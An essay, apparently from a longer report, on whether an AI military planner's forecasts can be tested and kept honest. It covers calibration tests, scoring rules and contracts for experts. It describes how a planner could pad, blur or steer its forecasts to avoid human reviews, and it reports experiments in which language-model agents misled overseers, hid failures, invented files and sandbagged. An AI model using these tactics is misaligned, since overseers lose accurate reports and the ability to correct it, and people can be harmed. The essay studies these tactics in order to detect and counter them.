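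1. If either number has been accurate so far, or the planner has not used it yet, output that number.
2. If neither has been accurate, work out how many setbacks above half followed the 25% forecasts (the excess) and how many below half followed the 75% forecasts (the shortfall). Then choose at random, giving 75% a chance of excess / (excess + shortfall).

Suppose six setbacks followed ten forecasts of 25%, and three followed ten forecasts of 75%. The excess over five is 1 and the shortfall from five is 2, so the planner forecasts 75% with probability 1/3 and 25% with probability 2/3. If the next day brings a setback, the excess grows to 1.5 if the forecast was 25%, or the shortfall shrinks to 1.5 if it was 75%. If the day is quiet, the excess shrinks to 0.5 after a forecast of 25%, or the shortfall grows to 2.5 after a forecast of 75%. The squares of the two errors now add up to 5, and with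 these odds they will add up to 5.25 on average whether or not there is a setback.

Whatever the enemy does, that sum grows by at most 0.25 a day on average, so the errors grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of days. Together they average at most about 7 setbacks after 100 days and 71 after 10,000 days (0.7% of the days).

The same rule works when the planner can choose from many more percentages. It then chooses at random only between neighbouring ones, such as 61% and 63%, so its forecasts need not look odd. The planner uses only its own record, with no information about the enemy, the ground or the plan.

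In a short campaign the rule guarantees much less. After ten days the errors could still average 2.2 setbacks. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that no strategy can guarantee a generally faster rate of improvement. But chance alone would make an accurate planner miss by one or two setbacks in ten days, so a staff would have to tolerate errors of about that size anyway.

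A staff could look for patterns that a simple calibration check misses. In an example from *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), two quiet days always alternate with two days of setbacks. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, but it fails a check of the days after two quiet ones, which always bring a setback. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that, given enough time, an ignorant forecaster can pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out.

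### Any test of daily forecasts

A prequential test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the path that events took. Calibration checks and the doubting officer's bets are both prequential. A test is manipulable if a forecaster who knows nothing can be almost sure of passing it, whatever happens.

Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any prequential test with a fixed end date that reliably passes an informed expert. If an expert who gives the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, the ignorant forecaster can pass about as often by randomizing its forecasts in a suitable way, whatever sequence of events occurs.

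The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the events. If Nature chooses them by lottery and the forecaster knows the odds, the forecaster can report those odds and pass as often as an expert. This is true for every possible lottery. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that a single random strategy works about as well against all of them, even if the forecaster doesn't know which one Nature is using.

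For example, suppose the officer always bets as if the chance of a setback were 60%, and the planner knows this. If it issues its forecasts one evening at a time, it can output 60% every evening. Its forecast then always matches hers, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and her dollar never grows. If she splits her money among several rival forecasts, the planner can do the same by outputting their average, weighted by how much money she has on each.

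*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended Sandroni's result to tests that run forever, covering practically any prequential test that someone could write down. The extended result also holds when the forecaster predicts several days ahead. Asking for a new win probability every morning therefore doesn't prevent a planner that knows nothing from passing if the plan has an end date.

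Knowing something about how events arise doesn't necessarily help the tester either. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) considers processes in which the probability of a sequence depends on the number of setbacks but not their order. Even if the tester knows that the process is of this type, an ignorant forecaster can pass any prequential test that uses a finite amount of data and reliably passes an expert.

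These results are less damaging in practice than they sound. As Sandroni and Shmaya point out, the general proofs show that a cheating strategy exists but not how to construct it. The strategy may also need too much computing. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which most experts think is impossible. But an ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration check with almost no computing by using Foster's rule.

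The forecaster also has to know the test. Foster and Vohra argue that it can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests, but to do this it needs some idea of which tests are likely. Olszewski and Sandroni note that no forecaster can manipulate every prequential test at once. A headquarters therefore gains something by hiding the officer's bets from the planner.

### Asking for the whole forecast in advance

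Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the impossibility result by testing a forecaster's whole theory, a rule that gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. If each of ten days brings either a setback or quiet, a theory contains 1,023 probabilities. A prequential test can use only the ten that apply to the history that actually occurs.

Their test starts with an endless list of possible futures, chosen so that every possible run of opening days is the start of some future on the list. For each listed future, the tester picks a day such that the theory gives only a tiny chance that events will match that future through that day and later depart from it. The theory fails if events do this for any listed future.

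In a simplified version, the allowed chance is 1/64 for the first future on the list, 1/128 for the second, and so on. These allowances add up to 1/32, so a true theory fails at most about 3% of the time. Suppose the theory gives a 50% chance of a setback every day, and the first listed future is unbroken quiet. A first setback after at least six quiet days would then count against the theory. To calculate the chance that events will depart from a listed future later on, the tester needs forecasts for days in that future that events may never reach.

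The full test repeats this with ever smaller allowances, and a theory fails only if events count against it at every level. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that the true theory passes with probability one. They also prove that, whatever random method an ignorant forecaster uses to choose a theory, there are sequences of events on which the chosen theory is certain to fail. Those sequences form a large set in a topological sense, so whatever happens in the opening days, later events could still complete one of them.

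But a set of outcomes can be large in that sense and still have zero probability. Olszewski and Sandroni say they do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail the test, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They are not confident enough in the test to recommend it.

Their result is also limited because, given any finite list of possible processes, an ignorant expert can be very likely to pass under every one of them. Suppose there are ten possible models of the enemy, and a test rejects true theories at most 0.1% of the time. An expert who has no idea which model is right can submit the average of the ten as its theory. If one of the ten were chosen at random, that average would be the true theory, so it would fail at most 0.1% of the time. Under any one model, it can therefore fail at most ten times as often, or 1% of the time.

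The most important limit for a campaign is time. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a test that must end by a fixed date is manipulable even if the tester has the whole theory. They also describe a version of their test that can reject a theory after finitely many days but can never give a final pass. Foster and Vohra add that an ignorant forecaster might avoid rejection for an extremely long time. The theorem therefore does not show that advance commitment protects a headquarters from an ignorant planner during a twenty-day operation.

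#### What commitment still adds

Lodging a forecast in advance has practical advantages, even though such a forecast can still contain no knowledge. Foster's rule could be written out as a complete conditional forecast, with the random choices already made, and given to a custodian. But people could then read all of it. They might find that the chance of a setback on day six was 61% after one history and 63% after another, with no military reason for the difference. The officer could also choose her bets after reading the forecast, when the planner could no longer copy them. If forecasts are issued one evening at a time, reviewers never see what the planner would have forecast had events gone differently.

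A fixed list of probabilities is harder to fake than a conditional forecast. Suppose a planner gives ten daily chances of a setback, which it cannot change later, and one day's result doesn't affect the next. The staff accept the forecast if the number of setbacks is within four of the sum of those chances. An accurate planner will pass at least 98% of the time. To pass if every day brings a setback, the sum must be at least 6, and to pass if every day is quiet, it must be at most 4, so no list can pass in both campaigns. An ignorant planner will therefore fail at least half the time in one of the two, however it picks its list.

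This does not contradict the theorems, because they allow forecasts to depend on earlier events. An ignorant planner with that freedom could start at 50% and then forecast that each day would be like the last, which would match both campaigns after the first day. But a fixed list cannot account for days whose outcomes are connected, as with the storm in the ten-day plan.

A reasonable compromise is to let the planner submit separate forecasts for a few named events, such as a storm or the loss of a bridge, and explain why each event matters. The more events the staff allow, the more room an ignorant planner has to adjust.

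### Contracts that only an expert would accept

An employer could instead offer a contract that an expert would accept and a charlatan would refuse. Olszewski and Sandroni's contract pays the forecaster a fee but charges a larger penalty if the forecast fails the test. Suppose the fee is 1, the penalty is 5, and the test wrongly fails an expert 5% of the time. The expert expects to earn 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If the test is manipulable, a charlatan can expect about the same and will also accept. If it isn't, a charlatan who judges the contract by its worst case will refuse, because in some circumstances it would cost 4.

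*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines expertise as the ability to find things out, which may suit a planner better. Under its contract, the adviser receives a fee, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome happens. Unlike a charlatan, an expert can investigate before naming an outcome.

Their example also works on a battlefield. Suppose the enemy will attack in either the north or the south. One theory of its intentions gives the north a 75% chance, and the other gives the south a 75% chance. A patrol can identify the right theory 75% of the time. The fee is 7 and the penalty is 16.

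- An adviser who thinks the two theories equally likely, and has no patrol, will pay the penalty half the time and expects to lose 1.
- An adviser who can send a patrol names the direction it points away from. This lowers the chance of the penalty to 3/8, for an expected gain of 1 before the cost of the patrol.

If the patrol costs less than 1, the expert should accept and the undecided charlatan should refuse. A charlatan who is sure of the northern theory will still accept, because he thinks his risk is only 25% and expects to gain 3. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan regardless of his beliefs. Without the chance to investigate, such a contract would deter no charlatans at all.

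A fee affects an AI planner only if its training has made it act on such rewards. But the idea suggests a test without payment. Over many exercises, a staff could let the planner request reconnaissance before it commits, then check whether its forecasts score better after the reports than before. Foster's rule ignores such reports, so the forecasts of a planner using it would not improve.

### Comparing rival forecasters

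In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, because anyone can achieve calibration. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a remainder they call refinement. Lower refinement is better, and a forecaster achieves it by sorting events into groups with very different success rates.

In the opening example of ten plans, the cautious planner had no calibration error, so all of its 0.24 score was refinement. The overconfident planner's 0.30 consisted of 0.10 calibration error and 0.20 refinement. Correcting its probabilities would lower its score to 0.20, the same as the discerning planner's. An ignorant planner can remove its calibration error over time, but it has no general way to tell good plans from bad.

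Whether 0.20 is a good score depends on how predictable the events were. Foster and Vohra therefore consider proper scoring rules useful for comparing two forecasters but not for testing one alone. They describe a result by Al-Najjar and Weinstein showing that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify that forecaster as reliably as the tester likes within a fixed time. The comparison resembles the officer's running product, with a second planner supplying the rival forecasts.

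The result depends on one of the forecasters being informed. Olszewski and Sandroni have shown that if neither is informed, both can pass a comparative test without coordinating. And if two planners are both ignorant, the one with the better forecasts may have been lucky.

The rivals must not see each other's forecasts, because a planner that knows nothing can exploit a good rival's work. It can replace each probability the rival gives with the rival's success rate so far at that probability. If the rival's "100%" plans have succeeded 80% of the time, the copier outputs 80%. In the long run, the copier's Brier score will be no worse than the rival's refinement, which is the rival's Brier score minus its calibration error. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that this method also works for a wide range of other proper scoring rules. Without sealed forecasts, a headquarters could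 prefer the copier to the planner that did the work.

*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) combines comparison with a contract that pays each expert the amount by which its Brier score beats its rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.05 and an ignorant expert thinks the true chance of an event could be either 20% or 80%. Its safest forecast is 50%, but if the rival knows the truth, that forecast will lose by 0.09 on average, leaving a net loss of 0.04 after the bonus. An informed expert always expects to receive at least the bonus.

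This contract needs only one event, which is an advantage when campaigns are rare. But it works only if ignorant experts are extremely cautious and think their rival may be informed. Two ignorant experts both collect the bonus if they submit identical forecasts, as two AI planners trained on the same war games easily could.

Comparison also works better for forecasts than for plans. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that being able to identify the better-informed of two forecasters does not mean being able to choose between two decision-makers when nobody can see what would have happened under the advice not taken. A headquarters with two planners should therefore have both forecast the events of the plan it is carrying out.

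## Can a planner misreport the setbacks it expects?

A planner that knows the odds of setbacks can still mislead a headquarters about them. If its training rewarded plans that ran to completion, its outputs will tend to keep people from stopping the plan. It could pad its forecast with setbacks it doesn't expect, so that real trouble looks normal. It could also make its forecasts too vague to be proved wrong, or steer the operation to fit them, for instance by accepting losses it could have avoided.

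In one short campaign, people have little chance of catching padding, vagueness or steering. Over several campaigns, the staff can see padding in the planner's record, and vagueness too if they score the forecasts properly. Steering is the hardest to detect, and one obvious remedy for padding encourages it.

### Padding

In the ten-day plan, the doubting officer bets on a 60% chance of a setback on each late day. If the planner honestly forecasts 20%, each late setback triples her money. If it says 50% instead, a setback multiplies her money by only 60/50, or 1.2. Even five setbacks in a row bring it to only about 2.5, so an alarm set at 20, or even at 5, can never sound.

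A much smaller exaggeration causes most of the drop in detection. Padding the forecast to 30% cuts the share of unsound plans caught from 37% to 8% but hardly affects the planner's accuracy. When the true chance is 20%, this padding worsens the expected Brier score for each late day by only 0.01, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 50%, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration.

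Padding can be detected, because a sound plan will have fewer setbacks than forecast. An officer who suspects that the true chance of a setback is 20% can bet on that against the stated 50%. A quiet day then multiplies her money by 1.6, and a setback multiplies it by 0.4. On average she needs about 16 late days to reach 20, but the plan has only five, and even five quiet days would bring her only to 10.5. She would have to carry her winnings over from one plan to the next, and would typically catch the planner during its fourth plan, after three plans without a working alarm. If those plans were unsound, she might never catch it, because setbacks on 60% of days would make a forecast of 50% look reasonable.

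Padding the forecast may make a commander less likely to choose the plan in the first place. With late days at 50%, the forecast implies 5.5 setbacks instead of 4, and a commander with a choice of plans might prefer another. A planner therefore has a reason to understate setbacks to get its plan adopted and to overstate them to keep it going. But if the commander has only one plan to consider, nothing discourages padding.

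The planner can also forecast more setbacks than it expects while still giving a 90% chance of success. The staff should ask what that figure would be after four late setbacks. If the answer is still 90%, the planner is treating those setbacks as harmless, and the staff need other indicators that would reveal a failing plan.

### Forecasts that are vague but calibrated

A staff can reject a forecast that has no date or probability, but a planner can also mislead by giving exact probabilities that are closer to the average than its knowledge justifies. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, worked out how far an informed forecaster can shift its probabilities this way if people check only its calibration.

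In their example, the weather has an 80% chance of staying the same from one day to the next. An honest forecaster therefore gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. In a sample of ten days, it rains on four of the five days given 80% and one of the five given 20%, so the forecaster passes. A second forecaster says only 60% or 40%. It rains on three of the five days given 60% and two of the five given 40%, so this forecaster passes too. A third says 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day, and fails.

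The second forecaster can keep this up indefinitely by mixing days with different true chances under the same forecast. If it says 60% on three days, and the true chance is 80% on two of them and 20% on the third, the average chance is 60%, which matches the forecast. Jain and Perchet prove that in the long run a calibrated forecaster can misreport only through this kind of mixing. Its forecasts must be a mean-preserving contraction of the true probabilities, meaning that they have the same average but lie closer together. An informed forecaster can therefore make its forecasts less informative but cannot bias them on average. The proof assumes that the weather has stable long-run frequencies and that failing the test carries a heavy penalty.

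A planner can get many more of its plans continued by blurring, which means giving the same forecast to plans with different chances of success. Suppose half of its plans have an 80% chance of success and half have 20%, and the commander continues any plan with a stated chance of at least 60%. If the planner is honest, 50 plans in 100 continue. It can instead say 60% for all 50 good plans and 25 of the bad ones, and 20% for the rest. Of the 75 plans given 60%, 45 succeed, which is 60%, so the planner is perfectly calibrated even though half of its bad plans continue.

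The commander gains nothing from this planner's knowledge, because at exactly 60% continuing is worth no more to him than stopping. On average, he does no better than if he had stopped all 100 plans. This is the standard result of Bayesian persuasion, a theory about influencing a rational person by choosing what information to reveal. The informed side normally has to commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, but Jain and Perchet show that a calibration test lets a forecaster gain as much without that commitment.

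A planner can do the same with the ten-day plan by forecasting a 40% chance of a setback every day, instead of 60% early and 20% late. Its forecasts have the right average and will be calibrated over many sound plans. But the officer's bets on 60% now gain much less from late setbacks, and the alarm at 20 goes off for only 5% of unsound plans.

#### Why sharpness has to count

All these blurred forecasts are less sharp than honest ones. A staff can therefore discourage blurring by rewarding sharpness as well as calibration, as the Brier score does. On that score, where lower is better, the honest rain forecaster averages 0.16 and the one that says 60% or 40% averages 0.24. In the example of the 100 plans, honest forecasts score 0.16 and blurred ones 0.22.

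But the staff cannot detect blurring from a score of 0.22 alone, so they still need a rival forecast. A second forecaster who knew the true pattern of the ten-day plan could show that the 40% forecast was blurred, but at level 20 this would take about 35 days of fighting on average.

A planner rewarded for sharp forecasts may also still gain by blurring them somewhat. Jain and Perchet describe a financial website that earns a reputation from precise forecasts but keeps its users longer with vague ones. The true chance of a good market is always 5% or 95%. For one balance of the two motives, the website's best calibrated policy is to say 15% or 85%, and one forecast in nine is then on the wrong side of 50%. The more the website values its reputation for precision, the closer its forecasts get to the true chances. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honesty the best policy.

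They also show that a commander can do worse by relying on experience instead of the test. In their example, the forecaster uses two labels honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps them. The other player keeps choosing whatever has worked best after each label, and is slow to notice the swap. The forecaster earns about 2.5 points a round, compared with 2 under the calibration test. A headquarters should therefore keep checking a planner even if its forecasts were good in earlier exercises.

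### Steering events to fit the forecast

In the river crossing, the planner gave a 96% chance that the town would fall by the end of day five. Suppose that on day four a spare battalion could save it. If the town holds, its survival will trigger a review, so a planner that avoids reviews will not recommend sending the battalion, and the garrison will be lost as forecast. This is a drawback of reviewing good surprises, because a rule that reacted only to bad news would give the planner no such reason to let the town fall.

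Rewarding accuracy can have the same effect on a planner with no stake in avoiding reviews. If a town is certain to fall, the planner can forecast its fall and get a perfect Brier score of 0, whereas an honest forecast for a town with an even chance of holding scores 0.25. A planner trained only to score well would therefore do better to abandon the town and make its fall certain.

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast has no influence on the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proves that they stop rewarding honesty when it does. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and announcing a forecast moves the chance a fifth of the way towards the announced figure. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by announcing 77%, which raises the true chance to about 71%. Exaggerating helps because a more predictable event is easier to score well on.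 Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, reach the same conclusion and calculate limits on how much such forecasts can differ from what the forecaster believes.

Officers can sometimes detect that a planner is steering events because the events match its forecasts too well. If a planner gives twenty independent events an 80% chance each, all twenty should happen only about 1% of the time. An officer who bets everything on each event happening, at the forecast's odds, would grow the starting stake to more than 20 times its size after fourteen in a row. But a planner that intends to make an event happen can honestly give it a 99% chance. The forecast is then accurate, and the harm lies in what the planner gave up to make the event happen. Only someone who asks what else the force could have done will notice that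 harm.

### Factories and share prices

People whose bosses judge them against their own forecasts have long padded and steered. Accountants call the padding budget slack. Jensen (2003) claims that gaming is rampant in most companies' budgeting. At one company he gives as an example, the finance and strategy chiefs set the profit target by working backwards from Wall Street's estimates before the heads of the business units prepared their own forecasts.

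Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* analyses a Soviet reform, begun in 1971, that was meant to stop factory managers from understating how much they could produce. Under the old system, a manager earned a bonus for beating a target, so he tried to convince his superiors that he could produce very little. He also avoided beating the target by a wide margin, because the planners might base next year's target on this year's output.

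Under the reform, the planners proposed a target and the factory could choose a different one. The factory's bonus depended on its chosen target and its output. Suppose the proposed target is 100 units, with a bonus of 1,000 roubles. The factory gains 10 roubles for each unit it adds to the proposed target and 7 for each unit it produces above its chosen target, and loses 13 for each unit it falls short of its chosen target. The table shows the bonus of a factory that can produce exactly 120 units.

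| Target the factory chooses | Bonus in roubles |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,140 |
| 120 | 1,200 |
| 140 | 1,140 |

The factory earns the most by reporting honestly. If it is unsure of its output, it does best under these rates to set a target it has an even chance of reaching. The scheme is in effect a proper scoring rule for a single number. It works because the factory is rewarded for setting a higher target but is then judged against that target. Similarly, a commander who chooses between plans by their forecasts puts pressure on a planner not to overstate the setbacks it expects.

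Weitzman thought the scheme clever but wanted to see it work before judging it. It reduced managers' fear of higher future targets but didn't remove it, and factories reportedly struggled to understand the rules. According to lecture slides by Grigoriadis, letting factories raise their own targets did not work in practice. In *Combining Company's Objectives and Forecast under the Soviet Incentive System*, Cheng (2022) adapts the idea to debt collectors' pay and considers the company's choice of target the key to success.

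The reform also encouraged steering. A factory that was going to miss its target would make an extra effort whenever the effort cost less than the penalty. Weitzman counts this as an advantage, because other factories could rely on the promised goods. In a campaign, steering could mean taking a hill on the forecast day by firing shells that the force needs a week later. A similar trade-off may have occurred in Chinese state-owned firms after 1978, where *Short-Run Incentives and Myopic Behavior* associates bonuses for meeting targets with a small rise in labour productivity in the short run and a large fall in the long run.

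Company managers can similarly influence the profit forecasts they are judged against. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) describes the allegation that analysts start with optimistic forecasts and then lower them to a level the company can beat. Managers can encourage this by issuing pessimistic guidance. Rees and Twedt (2010) studied 8,635 cases of company guidance from 1993 to 2006. According to CXO Advisory's summary of their results, 63% of the guidance was negative, and firms that issued guidance met or beat analysts' forecasts 79% of the time, compared with 55% for firms that issued none.

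Padding explains only part of that 24-point gap. Some of the guidance will have corrected forecasts that really were too high, and firms that choose to give guidance may differ from firms that don't. Padding also hurt the firms, because lower guidance depressed their share prices.

Managers' response to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s is more worrying for a headquarters. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal found in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* that managers relied less on accounting choices that steer reported profits up towards the forecast, and more on guidance that moves the forecast towards the result. They also met or narrowly beat forecasts less often, so total gaming may have fallen. But a headquarters that polices only padding or only steering should expect more of the other.

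### What AI systems have done

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 show that language-model agents sometimes mislead the people they work for. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models 1,532 tasks, each in two versions. One version had routine instructions, and the other added something that made a misleading report more attractive, such as a reward, a penalty, weak checking or conflicting demands.

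| Type of task | Average share of misleading runs with the added inducement |
|---|---|
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 87% |
| Reporting the results of using tools | 51% |
| Programming | 37% |

Without the inducement, 31% of runs on the long tasks were misleading. Another AI model made these judgments, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97 of the 100 cases they checked.

Long tasks are the most like a campaign, because the agent has to correct its earlier records as new facts come in. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents misled least often in programming because tests can expose a false claim. They found that good behaviour under routine instructions predicts little. Grok 4.5 misled in 3% of the long tasks under routine instructions and in nearly all of them with an inducement. A planner that reports honestly in a relaxed exercise could therefore behave differently when people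 at headquarters badly want to hear that the plan is working.

Subtle pressure may lead to more misreporting than obvious pressure. Claude Opus 5 gave misleading reports in 59% of tasks with a single incentive but in only 19% when the researchers added three more, mostly because it refused to do the task. The test covered only that model.

Some agents mislead without any inducement. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven older models on 200 tasks that they could not properly complete because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agents often hid the failure, and some invented the missing file. Instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little. Guo and colleagues do not assume that the models had learned a policy of deceiving people. If the behaviour is more like a habit than a strategy, scoring the planner during operations may not deter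 it.

Research on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, comes closer to padding. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower and mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, the experiment shows that a model can act this way but doesn't measure how often one would do so unprompted.

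*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with no training in deception underperformed after the researchers gave them cues about the consequences of the evaluation. In programming tasks, the models wrote that they intended to underperform but still produced correct code. Like the results of Xu and colleagues, this suggests that misreporting is less common when people can check the output, which is a reason to prefer dated forecasts of observable events.

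None of these experiments tested whether a planner would try to prevent a review by overstating the setbacks it expects in its own long plan. The agents misreported work they had already done or deliberately answered questions badly. The errors that researchers have measured in agents' forecasts of their own success are mostly honest overconfidence, which would probably lead a planner to forecast too few setbacks.

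A staff could test for padding with the paired design that Xu and colleagues used. They would ask for the same forecast in two separate sessions, and tell the planner in only one of them that its figures will be used to set when people review the plan. If the planner consistently forecast more setbacks when told this, over many plans, padding would be the most likely explanation. A planner that recognised the test could still pass it by padding both forecasts equally.

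### Counter-measures

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only for a forecaster that cares about nothing but its score. Suppose a planner expects a 20% chance of a setback on each of five late days but reports 50%. It loses 0.45 Brier points on average. If its training made finishing the plan worth ten points, the exaggeration is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4.5 percentage points. If the planner reports 30% instead, the exaggeration only has to raise that chance by more than half a percentage point.

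*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to correct for such an interest. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and the weather forecaster has a relative who owns the banquet hall. The mayor can restore honesty by paying the forecaster an ordinary proper score plus an amount that cancels out what he gains from the choice of venue. She has to know how much he gains. If she knows only roughly, he may still shade his forecast, but Boutilier shows that the harm is limited. She can reduce that harm by making the score punish errors more heavily near the point where her decision changes. An AI's developers may not know what the system learned to pursue, even though they know what rewards they used in training.

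Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed salary and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. He doubts that this would work for AI systems, since it is unclear how to penalise one. The auditor would also need some idea of the true probability.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Predicting a surge in Covid cases can lead a government to impose restrictions that prevent it, so there may be no single correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that giving a separate forecast for each possible response solves this problem, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. A planner could likewise give the town's chances with and without the spare battalion, which would show the commander on day one that the town could be saved.

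Ordinary proper scores still fail here because events can test only the forecast for the option the commander chose. The planner can therefore safely understate the value of the battalion. Boeken and colleagues propose, as one solution, tying the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker and adding a proper score. For a planner, that means training it on how the commander values the result, including the lives lost, and not just on victory.

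If a headquarters runs several planners and keeps only the one with the best score, it encourages bold forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and nobody knows which. An honest forecaster says 50% for every toss. Over a long series, it will almost certainly lose to a rival that guessed the coin's bias correctly. Planners that all face the same enemy are in a similar position, so a headquarters should judge them on several campaigns before choosing one.

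Fixing the forecast before the operation prevents one kind of manipulation. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) finds that experts paid for each improvement on the latest public forecast can profit by making several predictions, and that limiting each expert to one prediction restores honesty. But under that limit, some experts will wait too long and others will commit before they have all their information. A headquarters can set the deadline itself, but the committed forecast will omit anything the planner learns afterwards.

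#### A second forecaster

A second forecaster with no stake in the plan can reveal padding before the operation begins. If the planner forecasts 50% for the late days and the second forecaster 20%, the staff can ask why. They could also base the alarm on whichever forecast is less pessimistic. That restores the 37% detection rate in this example, and padding then works only if both forecasters pad.

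This makes the staff depend on the second forecaster's accuracy. If it forecasts 10% when the true figure is 20%, the alarm will go off for about 8% of sound plans instead of 1.2%.

Independence is also hard to maintain. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis describe stock analysts, who are supposed to be an outside check on companies, keeping their profit forecasts low to please managers while giving clients the good news in the text of their reports. A second AI that shares the planner's developer, training or goals could have a similar bias even if the two never communicate.

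#### Good surprises and hidden triggers

Reviewing results that turn out better than forecast makes it risky for a planner to overstate the setbacks it expects, though the evidence builds up slowly. Such reviews also give the planner a motive to let the town fall as forecast. To limit that, a commander can order units to take any opportunity to save people that takes few resources, whatever the forecast says. The commander can also keep the forecast from the officers who carry out the plan, so that they don't try to make it come true themselves. Before each irreversible decision, the planner should also have to list the losses it could avoid and what avoiding them would require.

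The staff can require the forecast before they choose the trigger for a review, and keep the trigger secret. If a review follows any event forecast at 5% or less, a planner with that information can raise an entry from 4% to 6% and barely affect its score. Without that information, it has to pad by more to be safe, and larger padding is easier to detect. Secrecy does not remove the incentive to pad, however, since a higher forecast of setbacks makes a review less likely under almost any threshold. The planner could also learn the rule over many operations, since its developers might train it on records that show when reviews took place.

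Padding the forecast helps the planner only to the extent that it prevents reviews. A headquarters can reduce the benefit by also holding some reviews on fixed or random dates, whatever the forecast. These reviews take staff time, and reviewers will sometimes have no reason to doubt the plan. They would then need evidence that the planner did not supply, such as the second forecaster's figures or the results of patrols.

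## Does a fixed forecast survive an enemy who adapts?

Even an honest forecast can become useless within days, because the enemy reacts and the commander changes the plan in response. The headquarters then has either an outdated forecast or one that the AI rewrites whenever it proves wrong. The best compromise is probably to keep using the original forecast until people change the plan, and to treat any large revision the AI makes to it as a reason for review.

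### The case that war defeats forecasts

*Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (Beyerchen, 1992) argues that the Prussian general and theorist Carl von Clausewitz saw war as what scientists now call a nonlinear system. In such a system, effects can be out of proportion to their causes, and the whole can differ from the sum of its parts. In war, for example, a minor delay by one soldier can have enormous effects, and a victory may rally the losing side instead of breaking it. Clausewitz attributed much of this to the enemy, "an animate object that reacts". An enemy may also try to change whatever rules there are.

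Beyerchen's example is a pendulum swinging over three equally strong magnets. It obeys simple laws, but a difference in its starting position too small to measure can send it along a different path, so in practice nobody can repeat a run exactly.

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) uses the same ideas to argue that AI cannot reliably make the predictions and judgements that command requires. Machine-learning predictions get worse when data is sparse or unreliable, and there is so little data on nuclear war that a system would have to learn from simulations. Johnson also expects algorithms to fail in new situations, where people can infer the best explanation from a few clues and improvise.

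If causes too small to measure decide battles, human commanders can't predict the results either. Johnson accepts that commanders' decisions are far from perfect, and claims only that experience, emotion and luck give them "a sporting chance" of sound political and ethical judgement. His case is mainly theoretical, and he was writing about systems trained on fixed data. Some newer agents revise their predictions as news arrives, although they tend to stay too close to their first predictions.

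The argument also counts against the AI's plan at least as much as against its forecast, because the plan depends on predictions about how the enemy will respond. If those predictions are worthless, comparing a committed forecast with events may show this within days. Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that good generals make fine plans but "also understand that events will not conform to them". A review trigger prepares a headquarters for events that depart from its plan.

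### Honest probabilities in an unpredictable war

The scheme needs honest probabilities, not accurate predictions of what will happen. Beyerchen says that even with the pendulum, people can anticipate the general kind of pattern, though not the path. Clausewitz compared war to a game of cards, and a good card player can estimate the odds without knowing the next card.

How well a planner can do this depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Beyerchen borrows three sources from the mathematician Henri Poincaré:

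- Many small causes may combine, as with breakdowns among a thousand lorries. The total follows statistical laws, so a planner can give good probabilities for it.
- A tiny cause may grow into a large effect. A planner can allow for this by making its forecasts wider for later dates, for example by giving an 80% chance that losses will be between 100 and 200 by day two, and between 200 and 1,500 by day fifteen.
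- Two things that the planner treated as separate may affect each other, such as a bombed town and a road that its refugees then block. The planner's model leaves this out, so its probabilities will be wrong, and people may learn of the error only when events depart from the forecast.

In the last two cases, the alarm goes off only after the small cause has had its large effect, which may be too late to help.

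A wide forecast is still useful if results vary as much as it implies. A commander who sees a range of 200 to 1,500 knows to keep a large reserve. Over many plans, the staff can also check whether the ranges are the right width, since about 80% of results should fall inside an 80% range. If 99% do, the planner is making its ranges too wide.

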